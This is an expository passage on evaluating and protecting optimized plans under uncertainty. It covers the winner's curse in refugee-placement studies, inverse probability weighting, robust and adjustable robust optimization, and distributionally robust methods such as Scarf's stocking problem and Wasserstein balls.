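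A model of the correct form can have the same problem if it is regularized, meaning that the fitting method pulls uncertain coefficients toward zero to keep them stable. Suppose almost all refugees went to city B and very few to city A. In both cities, an outcome such as income equals bx, where x is a personal score that averages zero. The model includes one effect of x shared by both cities and an additional effect in B. With so few people in A, the data show only that the two effects add up to b. Regularization splits b evenly between them, so the model predicts bx in B but only bx/2 in A.

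When a person's score x is negative, bx/2 is a smaller loss than bx, so the plan assigns that person to A. If x has a standard deviation of 1, the plan's predicted benefit is about 0.2b per person higher than its actual benefit. A second model trained on fresh data with the same regularization will split the effect the same way, so it will appear to confirm the prediction. Enough data on people in A would correct this error, whereas no amount of data would help in the dose example. Until then, the model can pass every test of accuracy and stability, because those tests mostly involve people in B.

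### Refugee placements that could not help

Bastani and colleagues then tested model-based evaluation on a realistic problem, refugee resettlement. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and others proposed in *Science* that resettlement agencies use machine learning to place refugees in the cities where they are most likely to find work. That paper and a later one by Narges Ahani and others both used model-based evaluation and reported employment gains of 22 to 75 percent.

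The simulation copies the American setting of the 2018 paper, with 43 locations of limited capacity, but no placement can improve total expected employment. Each refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. If two refugees swap locations, one's chance rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so as long as every location is full, every assignment has the same expected employment. A plan could raise employment only if some refugees did especially well in particular locations, and the simulation leaves that out.

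Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of another 1,000, and repeated the placement 250 times. With the type of model and evaluation used in the 2018 paper, the reported employment gain was about 60 percent, and all of that gain was false. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though their ranking changed with the simulation's settings. Ahani's paper had also evaluated its plan with models trained on random resamples of the original data. In the simulation, this method removed most of the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another, and did not reduce it for the third.

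The simulation shows that the evaluation method would have indicated a large gain whether or not there was one. As Bastani and colleagues themselves point out, it doesn't show that the real placement plans are useless.

### Relying on real outcomes

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) avoids predictions altogether. It looks only at the people who, by chance, already received the treatment that the plan would give them. Suppose the plan would send a refugee to a city that took 10 percent of arrivals at random. There was a one in ten chance that she went there, and if she did, her outcome counts ten times. On average, then, she counts once. The estimated number of people employed under the plan is

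sum of Y/p over everyone whose actual city matches the plan,

where Y is 1 for someone who found work and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the person was sent to that city. The estimate is unbiased as long as these outcomes played no part in choosing the plan.

The estimate has high variance because most of the data go unused. If 43 cities were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match the plan. With an employment rate near 34 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 19 percentage points either way, which is more than most plausible gains. Holding out 33,000 refugees for the test would reduce that to about 3 points either way, but few agencies can spare that many.

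Augmented IPW usually reduces the variance by combining the two approaches. It starts with the model's average prediction for everyone under the plan, then adds the model's average error among the people who match, weighted as before. If the probabilities are right, a bad model makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

Both versions require that the old assignments were random, or at least that the analyst knows everything that influenced them. If caseworkers sent the most employable refugees to certain cities for reasons they didn't record, the weights will be wrong. Both also assume that one person's placement doesn't affect another's outcome, which might not hold if the plan sends many people with the same skills to the same town.

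Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. That is enough to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but too little for IPW to show that the model is wrong. The overseer sees a precise estimate from the model next to an unbiased IPW estimate with a huge margin of error, and finds the precise one more persuasive.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

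Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by re-evaluating the 2018 placements with real outcomes. They also trained new models and tested them on refugees who arrived in 2016. About 34 percent of the refugees had found work under the actual placements. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

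| Placements | Model-based | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, small locations merged | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New models, everyone placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New models, placed on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

The reply reports ten such variations. The IPW estimate was positive in all ten, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, though in four the interval included zero. The model-based estimate was sometimes higher than the IPW estimate and sometimes lower. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains.

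This is good evidence that the placements would help, but weaker evidence about how much. The ten variations use mostly the same refugees, so they don't confirm the result independently. Every interval for the original plan includes a gain of 5 points, and if that were the true gain, the model would have predicted more than twice the true gain. The results also depend on the agency having placed these refugees without regard to their job prospects. Bansak and colleagues believe it did, based on statistical checks and conversations with its staff.

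They suggest that regularization may have protected their models. If a model detects that some refugees do better in certain cities but underestimates the difference, the plan will be sound and its promise too low. In the example with cities A and B, regularization had the opposite effect because it created a difference between cities that did not exist. An overseer therefore can't tell from the type of model whether a plan's promise is too high or too low, and needs real outcomes to find out.

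### Plans that a test can confirm

A good plan can still fail an IPW test because the test is too noisy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, propose taking the test into account when choosing the plan. Their method computes the plans for which neither the expected gain nor the expected z-score can be raised without lowering the other. The z-score is the estimated gain divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant.

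Suppose two stores currently decide by coin flip each week whether to offer a discount. In both, sales average 1 above normal with the discount and 1 below without it. Sales vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in the first store and 0.1 in the second. The plan with the highest expected gain always offers the discount in both stores. It raises average sales by 1 per store compared with the coin flips, but in a test on one week of data from each store, its expected z-score is only 1.99.

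The plan with the highest z-score always offers the discount in the second store but offers it only 50.5 percent of the time in the first. Its expected gain is about half as large, at 0.505, but its expected z-score is 10. The test compares the new plan with the current one, so a store where almost nothing changes adds almost no noise to the comparison. Plans chosen this way stay close to current practice wherever outcomes vary widely, and most keep some randomness in who gets which treatment.

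The analyst trains a model on one set of data, uses it to compute the available plans, and picks one. The analyst then tests that plan once, using IPW on held-out outcomes. If the model is wrong, the chosen plan may be a poor one, but the test is still valid because it uses real outcomes. It stays valid only if the analyst doesn't revise the plan after seeing the result and then test it again on the same data.

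The overseer must decide how much expected gain to give up for a plan that a test can confirm. In the example, always offering the discount in both stores is better, and an overseer who insists on strong evidence loses half the benefit. The loss may be temporary, because the first store's coin flips keep producing random data. With enough of it, a later test could justify always offering the discount there too.

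## How does robust optimization protect a plan against wrong inputs?

Fresh data can correct an overestimate of a plan's result, but the workshop will still be two machine hours short if a unit of x takes 2.1 hours instead of 2. Robust optimization guards against such shortages before anyone commits to a plan. The planner specifies the range of possible input values, called the uncertainty set. The computer then considers only plans that stay feasible for every value in the set and picks the one with the best guaranteed result.

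Suppose a unit of x may take anything from 1.9 to 2.1 machine hours. A plan that fits at 2.1 hours also fits at any lower figure, so the machine constraint becomes 2.1x + y ≤ 100. The best plan is then the one already computed for 2.1 hours, x = 18.2 and y = 61.8, which earns 1,782. If the estimate of 2 hours was right, the machines stand idle for 1.8 hours and the workshop earns 18, or 1 percent, less than it could have, a loss known as the price of robustness.

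Robust optimization handles uncertain earnings the same way. If a unit of x may earn anything from 27 to 33, the computer maximizes the lowest possible total, 27x + 20y. The plan stays the same, but its predicted earnings fall to 1,727. The workshop will earn at least that much as long as both inputs stay within their ranges.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that, under mild conditions, the robust plan's guaranteed earnings equal what the best plan for the worst inputs in the set would earn. The main condition, which the workshop meets, is that the errors in different constraints vary separately.

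### Turning endless conditions into one

With one uncertain number, the worst case is obvious. With many, it depends on the plan, because an error in the hours for a product matters only if the workshop makes that product. Let a_j be the estimated hours per unit of product j, d_j the largest possible error, and x_j the amount produced. The true hours per unit are a_j + d_jζ_j, where ζ_j lies between −1 and 1. If b hours are available, the constraint must hold for every combination of errors in the set, which means that

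sum of a_jx_j + (largest possible sum of d_jx_jζ_j) ≤ b.

The term in brackets is a reserve, the hours the plan leaves free if every estimate is right. Its size depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

The simplest set is a box, in which every coefficient can take its worst value at once. The reserve is then the sum of all the d_jx_j terms, and the problem remains linear. A. L. Soyster published the first method of this kind in 1973.

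The second shape is an ellipsoid, which requires the sum of the ζ_j² to be at most Ω². This allows a few large errors or many small ones, but not many large ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reserve is

Ω × √(sum of (d_jx_j)²).

The square root resembles the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors, which partly cancel each other out. The constraint is now curved, but modern software can solve large problems of this type.

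Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, wanted a set that was less cautious than the box but kept the problem linear. Their method protects against any Γ of the n uncertain coefficients taking their worst values together. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal plan, and setting it to n gives the box. The reserve is the sum of the Γ largest d_jx_j. Which ones are largest depends on the plan, so this is not yet a linear expression. Bertsimas and Sim used duality to make it one, by adding variables z and p_j, none of them negative, and replacing the constraint with

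sum of a_jx_j + Γz + sum of p_j ≤ b, where z + p_j ≥ d_jx_j for every j.

Any Γ of the d_jx_j add up to at most Γz plus the sum of the p_j, so the new constraint leaves a sufficient reserve. By strong duality, some choice of z and p_j gives exactly the reserve needed. If three products could overrun by 5, 3 and 1 hours and Γ is 2, the reserve should be 5 + 3 = 8 hours. Setting z to 3, the first p to 2 and the others to 0 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. Because the formulation is linear, the method also works when some decisions must be whole numbers.

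The table shows the workshop's best plans if the machine hours for x and y could both be off by 5 percent.

| Uncertainty set | x | y | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal plan) | 20 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 16.8 | 63.2 | 1,768 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 16.4 | 63.6 | 1,764 |
| Box | 15.2 | 64.8 | 1,752 |

When no reformulation like these is known, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) recommend an adversarial approach in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*. The computer solves the nominal problem, then searches the uncertainty set for the inputs that most violate the plan's constraints. It adds a constraint that the plan must work for those inputs, solves again, and repeats the search until it finds no violation. An overseer can run the same search on a finished plan, whoever computed it.

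### How likely a violation is

A budget of Γ doesn't rule out more than Γ errors, but it can make a violation very unlikely. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that each is as likely to be a given amount too high as too low. They first show that a violation requires a weighted sum of the ζ_j to reach Γ, with no weight above 1. For any positive θ, the chance of this is at most the expected value of exp(θ × the sum), divided by exp(θΓ). Independence lets them split the expected value into n factors, and symmetry keeps each factor below exp(θ²/2). The chance is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is lowest at θ = Γ/n, where it equals

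exp(−Γ²/2n).

With 200 uncertain coefficients, a Γ of 43 keeps the chance of violation below 1 percent. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which requires a Γ of only 34, or 17 percent of the coefficients. With 2,000 coefficients, a Γ of 105 is enough, or about 5 percent. With only five coefficients, Γ has to be 5, which makes the method as conservative as the box.

"The Price of Robustness" tested robust optimization on a loading problem with 200 items. Each item had a value and an estimated weight between 20 and 29, and the total weight of the items chosen could not exceed 4,000. The true weights could be up to 10 percent higher or lower than estimated.

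| Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value of the load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5,592 | none |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Nearly all of the safety therefore requires giving up less than a third as much value as complete safety does. However, the bound doesn't hold when errors are correlated. If the scale used to weigh the items reads too low, so that each is really 10 percent heavier, the load chosen with Γ = 36.8 will be about 7 percent over the limit. If the scale is equally likely to read too low or too high, the chance of overloading is 50 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

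Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for correlated errors, in which a few independent sources each affect many coefficients. The same bound applies, but n is the number of sources instead of the number of coefficients. With a single source, such as the scale, n is 1 and the planner needs full protection. An overseer who receives a probability of violation should therefore ask how many independent sources of error it assumes.

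The ellipsoid has a similar guarantee, with the probability of violation at most exp(−Ω²/2). If 100 products could each overrun by one hour, the box reserves 100 hours, while the budget and the ellipsoid each reserve about 30 to limit the chance of violation to 1 percent. The ellipsoid adapts better when a few terms dominate. If the plan makes only 30 of the 100 products, the ellipsoid's reserve falls to about 17 hours, but a budget with the same Γ still reserves 30.

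### What protection costs

In the NETLIB study, protecting against errors of up to 0.1 percent worsened the objective value by less than 1 percent, but the loss grows with the size of the errors. When Bertsimas and Sim fully protected PILOT4 against errors of up to 2 percent, the objective value worsened by 7.1 percent. Accepting a 2.3 percent chance of violation reduced the loss only to 6.9 percent. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so the errors cancel each other too little for a smaller uncertainty set to help much.

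Protection seems to worsen performance far more for the 40-ring antenna. Ben-Tal and colleagues redesigned it in their 2002 paper to withstand errors of 0.1 percent in the amplification. The largest unwanted response rose from 0.018 in the nominal design to 0.065 with an ellipsoid and 0.110 with a box. But errors of that size raised the nominal design's response to at least 97, while the robust designs stayed at about 0.065 and 0.110. With errors of 2 percent, twenty times what they were designed for, the robust designs reached only 0.071 and 0.115.

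The price of robustness compares the robust plan's performance with what the nominal plan would achieve if its inputs were exactly right. If the inputs are certain to be slightly wrong, as with the antenna, the nominal plan could not achieve that result, so the comparison overstates how much performance is lost by protecting the plan.

In another example, Ben-Tal and colleagues protected a design with almost no loss of performance. A truss is a frame of thin bars, and its compliance measures how much it gives way under a load. They first designed one to be as stiff as possible under a single specified load. When they applied a different load, 1 percent as large, the compliance was 17 times higher than under the load it was designed for. A robust design that also allowed for small stray loads was only 0.24 percent more compliant under the main load. Under the worst load in the uncertainty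 set, its compliance was 1.003, compared with more than 3,360 for the first design.

### Decisions that can wait

Basic robust optimization fixes every decision in advance, which can be very wasteful if some decisions can wait. Suppose a shop orders stock at the start of each week, and weekly demand is between 80 and 120 items. If it has to fix all its orders now and never run out, it must order 120 every week. If demand turns out to be 80, the surplus grows by 40 a week and reaches 400 after ten weeks. If the shop can store only 100 leftover items, no fixed plan works for more than two weeks. But if it starts with 120 items and each week orders as many as it sold the week before, it never runs out and never has more than 40 left over.

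Adjustable robust optimization searches for rules like this one. *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs* (2004) introduced it for linear problems in which some variables must be set before the inputs are known and others afterwards. A rule could in principle be any function of the observed inputs, and finding the best one is usually far too hard. Planners therefore often restrict the search to affine rules, which have the form

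decision = constant + weighted sum of the inputs observed so far.

The computer then only has to find the constant and the weights. If the coefficients that multiply the adjustable decisions are certain, this is about as easy as ordinary robust optimization.

In their 2009 book, Ben-Tal and colleagues compared the approaches on 768 randomly generated inventory problems. In every problem, the best affine rule had the same worst-case cost as the best rule of any kind. Fixing all orders in advance was impossible in 15 percent of the problems and at least doubled the worst-case cost in another 25 percent. They warn that affine rules can do much worse than the best rule when the aim is to minimize average cost instead of worst-case cost.

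An affine rule can't decide whether to open a factory, because it might call for 0.4 of one. Planners can instead split the uncertainty set into pieces and choose a separate plan for each. An example from *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* shows why this helps. The plan consists of two non-negative amounts, x₁ and x₂, that add up to 1 and must satisfy

px₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + qx₂ ≥ 1.

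Here p and q are uncertain numbers between 0.5 and 1.5 that always add up to 2. No single plan works for all their possible values. The first constraint has to hold when p is 0.5, which forces x₁ to be 0, and the second has to hold when q is 0.5, which forces x₂ to be 0. Two plans are enough, one with x₁ = 1 for when p is at least 1 and one with x₂ = 1 for when p is less than 1. Ordinary robust optimization doesn't benefit from the fact that p and q can't both be low, because it checks each constraint separately. How to split the set in larger problems remains a research topic, as in *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* (2026).

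Adjustable plans also give an overseer more to check. The shop's rule is feasible only if someone counts the week's sales and the supplier delivers on time, whereas a fixed plan needs neither.

### Building the set from data

The guarantee covers only inputs inside the uncertainty set, which the planner has to choose. The range can come from a manufacturer's tolerance or, if there isn't one, from a confidence interval. The workshop's twenty-five timings gave a range of 1.96 to 2.04 hours, and planning for 2.04 costs it 8 in earnings. With a hundred timings, the upper end falls to 2.02 and the cost to 4, so the workshop can work out whether more measurement would pay for itself. However, this range covers only the error in the average, and a bad batch of metal could still make a week's work take longer than the range allows.

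When many inputs are uncertain, planners often make the set too large. Gorissen and colleagues describe the mistake of choosing a set that contains the true inputs with the desired probability. The resulting plan is safer than intended because it also survives many inputs outside the set, such as those where the errors happen to help. For example, if there are ten independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a ball that contains all ten with 50 percent probability has a radius of 3.06, but a plan protected against that ball satisfies its constraint 99.9 percent of the time. Gorissen and colleagues give an even higher figure, apparently because they forgot to take a square root. A radius of 2.33 is enough for a 1 percent chance of violation, while a ball that contains the errors with 99 percent probability has a radius of 4.82 and requires about twice the reserve.

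The smaller ball is the right size if the errors arise after the plan is fixed, such as variation in how long next week's units take. It may be too small if the errors are in the estimates behind the plan, because the optimization will have favoured products whose hours were underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse, here affecting a constraint. The larger ball's 99 percent guarantee still holds, because the ball contains the true values with that probability whichever plan the computer picks.

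Both radii depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2002) advise planners to derive an ellipsoid from probabilities only if they have strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are very rare. Gorissen and colleagues also describe methods that build the set from historical records with statistical tests and don't require the errors to be independent. These methods still rely on the future resembling the records.

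### The charge of excessive caution

Critics object that robust optimization sacrifices too much to guard against events that will almost never happen. The box, which lets every input take its worst value at once, clearly does this in some problems. Bertsimas and Sim chose portfolios from 150 stocks with independent returns, where the stocks with higher expected returns were also riskier. Γ set how many stocks could do their worst at once. With Γ between about 17 and 41, the best portfolio spread the money over all 150 stocks and had an expected return of 16.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Above 41, the method put everything into the single stock with the best worst case. The expected return fell to 15 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The more cautious setting did worse on both measures because diversification offers no protection if every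 stock can do its worst at once.

Robust plans can also be needlessly poor when the worst case doesn't occur. Suppose that product A always earns 10, product B earns between 10 and 14, and they use the same resources. Both earn 10 in the worst case, so the computer may return a plan that makes only A, although B never earns less and usually earns more. Gorissen and colleagues credit Iancu and Trichakis with pointing this out in 2014. The remedy is to optimize a second time, maximizing earnings at the estimated inputs without reducing worst-case earnings.

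Defenders of robust optimization can fairly answer the general charge that it is too cautious by pointing out that the planner controls the size of the uncertainty set. Soyster's box is the most cautious choice, and the loading experiment shows how much a smaller set can save. Ben-Tal and colleagues add in their book that engineers already make the bars of a bridge 30 to 50 percent thicker than their calculations require, and that a larger uncertainty set adds the same kind of safety margin more systematically.

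They also criticize the main alternative, stochastic optimization, which assigns probabilities to the inputs and either maximizes the average result or limits the chance of a violation. Estimating the joint distribution of many inputs can take an unrealistic amount of data, so planners often work with an oversimplified guess. Even a correct probability may be little comfort to someone who faces the risk only once. A regular lottery player takes part in hundreds of draws, but a worker has one pension. (Distributionally robust optimization takes a middle course by protecting against a whole family of distributions.)

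This reply is weaker when the same kind of decision recurs and a violation does limited damage. A delivery company that overloads one van in fifty can send a second van, and over a year it will probably do better by accepting some overloads than by leaving space in every van. The case for protection is strongest when a violation is irreversible or very damaging. Maximin, the principle of judging plans by their worst case, is much older than robust optimization, and whether people should follow it is a separate question.

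Gorissen and colleagues thought in 2015 that practitioners were using robust optimization far less than they could. They advise planners to solve the nominal problem first, test how well the resulting plan withstands errors in the inputs, and add protection only if the plan does badly.

### Beyond the edge of the set

Ben-Tal and colleagues state in their book that the decision-maker takes responsibility for the consequences only when the true inputs lie inside the uncertainty set. Just outside it, a robust plan can fail as abruptly as a nominal one. The workshop's robust plan uses all 100 machine hours if a unit of x takes 2.1 hours. At 2.2 hours, the plan needs 101.8 machine hours, so the workshop can't carry it out. The optimization leaves the plan slack at the estimate but none at the edge of the set, so an overseer should examine the choice of 2.1 as closely as the proof.

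One extension, called the globalized robust counterpart, limits how quickly a violation may grow as the inputs move out of the set. In the workshop, each extra tenth of an hour beyond 2.1 adds 1.8 hours to the overrun, because the plan makes 18.2 units of x. A planner who found that growth too fast could require a plan with fewer units of x. This reduces the overrun, but the planner still has to decide where the set ends and how large an overrun is tolerable.

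Errors in the form of the model are harder to cover, because the set contains only values for inputs that the model includes. Suppose the workshop forgot the three hours it needs to reset its machines. If x takes exactly 2 hours, the 1.8 hours set aside for slow units happen to be unused and cover part of the reset, but the robust plan still overruns by 1.2 hours. The workshop could cover the whole reset by planning for 97 machine hours instead of 100, at a cost of another 27 in earnings. To do that, it would first have to suspect that something was missing and guess how many hours it would take.

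## What does distributionally robust optimization add?

Robust optimization treats all the input values in an uncertainty set alike, even if the planner knows that some are much more common than others. Stochastic optimization uses that knowledge but requires exact probabilities. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) requires only a family of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set. For each plan, DRO finds the distribution in this set that gives the worst expected result. It then picks the plan whose worst expected result is best.

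### Scarf's stocking problem

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering this approach in 1958. In his problem, a shop orders stock before it knows demand. Suppose it buys items for 4 each, sells them for 10 and throws away what it can't sell. It knows that daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, but not the shape of the distribution.

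If the shop could match its order to demand every day, it would earn 600 a day on average. Each missed sale costs it 6 in profit, and each unsold item costs it 4. If it orders q items and demand is D, its expected loss compared with perfect foresight is

4(q − 100) + 10 × (expected shortage),

where the shortage is D − q if demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise. The adversary therefore looks for the distribution with the largest expected shortage.

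The shortage equals half of |D − q| + (D − q). The second term averages 100 − q under every distribution in the set. The first term can't average more than the square root of the average of its square, which is

s = √(30² + (q − 100)²).

So the expected shortage is at most ½(s + 100 − q), the bound that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) attributes to Scarf. The adversary reaches it by making |D − q| always equal to s, so that demand is either q − s or q + s. Substituting the bound gives a worst-case loss of 5s − (q − 100). The slope of this expression is zero when (q − 100)/s = 0.2, which gives q = 106.1. In general, if the mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ, a missed sale costs m and an unsold item costs d, the best order is

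μ + (σ/2)(√(m/d) − √(d/m)).

With an order of 106, the shop can expect to earn at least 453 a day. In the worst distribution for this order, demand is about 76 on 60 percent of days and 137 on the rest. If the shop had assumed a normal distribution, it would have ordered 108 and expected to earn 484 a day. The table shows the same comparison for other purchase costs.

| Cost per item | Order, assuming normal demand | Scarf's order | Expected profit, assuming normal demand | Guaranteed expected profit |
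|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 62 | 60 | 47 | 10 |
| 4 | 108 | 106 | 484 | 453 |
| 1 | 138 | 140 | 847 | 810 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 248 | 982 | 960 |

In the first three rows, the caution changes the promise much more than the plan. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) recounts that Scarf noticed this too. His orders were close to those for normally distributed demand when the best stock level covered demand on 5 to 95 percent of days. In the last row the figure is 99 percent, and the orders differ greatly. In that row's worst distribution, demand is 97 on 99 days out of 100 and about 398 on the other day. At the opposite extreme, if an item costs 9.5, Scarf's rule is to order nothing, although the shop could expect to earn 19 if demand were normally distributed.

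The shop may not know the mean exactly either. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that a version of Scarf's rule remains optimal when the shop knows only a range for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. The worst case combines the lowest mean with the highest variance, so if the mean could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the shop would reduce its order from 106 to 96.

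### Fixing the moments

The mean and variance are moments, which are averages of powers of a quantity. In an ambiguity set with fixed moments, the adversary can put probability on any values as long as those moments stay the same.

The computer can avoid searching through the infinitely many such distributions by finding a quadratic function of demand that is never below the loss. The expected value of a quadratic depends only on the mean and the variance, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss for every distribution in the set. The computer chooses the quadratic's three coefficients to make this bound as low as possible. In Scarf's problem, the best quadratic for the shortage is (D − q + s)²/4s, which equals the shortage at exactly the two demands in the worst distribution. The proof that the workshop can't earn more than 1,800 uses the same kind of duality.

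A set defined only by fixed moments leaves out everything else the planner knows about the distribution. As Kuhn and colleagues note, very different distributions can have the same moments, so the set always includes some that plentiful data would rule out. Even if a shop had ten thousand days of demand data that fit a normal distribution almost perfectly, the promise would still be 453. Such sets are more useful for a new product, when the planner has little more than a rough mean and spread.

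### Reweighting the records

Other ambiguity sets, called balls, consist of all distributions within a certain distance (the radius) of the past records. The planner can shrink the radius as records accumulate. The distance can be defined by a divergence, which measures how much the adversary has changed the weight of each record.

Suppose a plan would have lost 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five recorded days. Each day has a weight of 0.2, so the average loss is 30. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in the weights. If the divergence is limited to 1/8, the adversary can raise the average loss to at most 35, by changing the weights to 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30.

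The increase equals the average of (relative change in weight × loss). Relative changes average zero, so the adversary gains only from differences between the losses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst average is

average loss + √λ × (standard deviation of the losses),

where λ is the limit on the divergence, provided that no weight would have to become negative. Here the second term is √(1/8) × 14.14 = 5. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, gives the general version: for small balls, every smooth divergence leads to approximately the same formula, apart from a constant.

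Another common divergence is relative entropy. For two distributions P′ and P, it is the sum over all outcomes of P′ × log(P′/P). Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version of the problem that charges the adversary for divergence instead of limiting it. They reduce the search for the worst weights to a search for one extra number. With relative entropy, even that number has a formula, and the quantity to minimize becomes

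(1/δ) × log(average of exp(δ × loss)),

where a larger δ means a lower charge and therefore more caution. With δ = 0.02, the five losses give 32.0.

When the adversary can only reweight the records, this kind of set excludes any outcome that isn't in them. If the shop has never recorded a day with demand above 150, the adversary can't add one. The divergence also doesn't depend on how far apart the values are, so a demand of 151 is as impossible as a demand of 1,000.

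### Moving the records

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart values are. If one distribution is a pile of sand to be rearranged into the shape of the other, the Wasserstein distance is usually the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel. If every day's demand is 30 higher, the new distribution is at a distance of 30 from the old one. With a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the records, the adversary may move the recorded values anywhere, including to values that never occurred, as long as the average move is at most ρ.

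Here too, duality reduces the adversary's problem to a search for a single number. By a theorem set out in Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, the worst expected loss is the lowest value, over all prices u ≥ 0, of

uρ + average over the records of [the largest value of (loss at the new point − u × distance moved)].

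The price u is what the adversary pays per unit of distance. For many loss functions, standard software can then solve the whole problem.

For some losses, the answer is even simpler. Suppose that moving a record by one unit raises the loss by at most L. An average move of ρ can then raise the average loss by at most Lρ. If the loss is a convex function of the input (its slope never decreases) and the input can take any value, the adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes. The worst expected loss is therefore

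average loss on the records + ρ × L.

So robustness amounts to penalizing sensitivity to the inputs, which is a form of regularization. Kuhn and colleagues report that several popular regularization methods can be interpreted this way.

The penalty can change which portfolio looks better. In the earlier two-asset example from DeMiguel and colleagues, the extreme portfolio of 635 and −535 percent had a forecast return of 14.4 percent, against 8.5 percent for an even split. Suppose we measure the distance between two sets of returns by the larger of the two assets' changes, and set ρ to one percentage point. Each asset's return can then differ from its forecast by up to one point. In the worst case, the extreme portfolio loses 6.35 + 5.35 = 11.7 points, while the even split loses one point. The guaranteed expected return is therefore 2.7 percent for the extreme portfolio and 7.5 percent for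 the even split.

In Scarf's shop, by contrast, the penalty does not affect the plan. One extra unit of demand costs the shop at most 6 however much it has ordered, so the worst expected loss is the average loss plus 6ρ for every order. The shop therefore orders exactly what it would have ordered without protection, but the result it can guarantee is worse. The adversary does the most damage by moving a few days' demand extremely far up, and no order of a reasonable size helps much against that.

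Wasserstein balls also contain many distributions that the planner has good reason to exclude. Suppose the records show no error on either of two days, and a plan loses half the squared difference between the two days' errors. Kharitenko and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution, with an average square of at most ρ, the worst expected loss is ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball also allows errors that are exactly opposite every time, which doubles the worst expected loss to 2ρ. The paper develops a series of approximations that exclude such cases.

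A single limit on the average move lets the adversary use all of it on the few records that matter most to the plan, whereas sampling error would normally be spread over all of them. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) instead divide the range of values into regions and set a limit for each. In their simulations, this could lead to better decisions than an ordinary ball, but they have not yet derived guarantees for a finite number of records.

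### Choosing the radius

The most direct way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent probability. As in robust optimization, the guarantee then covers whichever plan the computer picks, so that plan's true expected loss is no higher than its worst expected loss across the distributions in the ball.

Such a guarantee usually requires that the records are independent and come from the same distribution that will apply when someone carries out the plan. It also requires some limit on how common extreme values are, since no finite set of records can rule out a very rare disaster. Gotoh and colleagues add that some finite-sample bounds depend on quantities that are difficult to compute, and that bounds of this type tend to be loose. For Wasserstein balls, the amount of data required grows quickly with the number of inputs. With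 k > 2 inputs, the distance between n records and the true distribution typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), so halving the distance with ten inputs takes about a thousand times as many records.

A much smaller ball is often enough, because the overseer needs a reliable figure for one plan, not for every possible plan. Lam points out that a set of reweighted records cannot contain a continuous distribution, yet its worst average can still be a valid upper limit on the true expected loss. With n records and a chi-squared limit of 2.7/n, the worst average is the recorded average plus 1.64 standard errors, which is the ordinary one-sided 95 percent confidence limit. With 100 records, that adds 0.16 standard deviations. In large samples with few decisions, this margin also covers the optimizer's curse, because the curse shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the margin only in proportion to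 1/√n.

Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the radius by the bootstrap, which imitates fresh data by drawing new samples from the records with replacement. The analyst computes a plan from each new sample for a range of radii and scores it on the original records. The analyst then compares the average result and its variance as the radius grows, and picks a radius where the variance has fallen substantially but the average has barely changed. In their test on a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data, sets chosen to contain the truth with 90 to 99 percent probability led to very cautious portfolios. Choosing the radius by the average result alone would have provided no protection.

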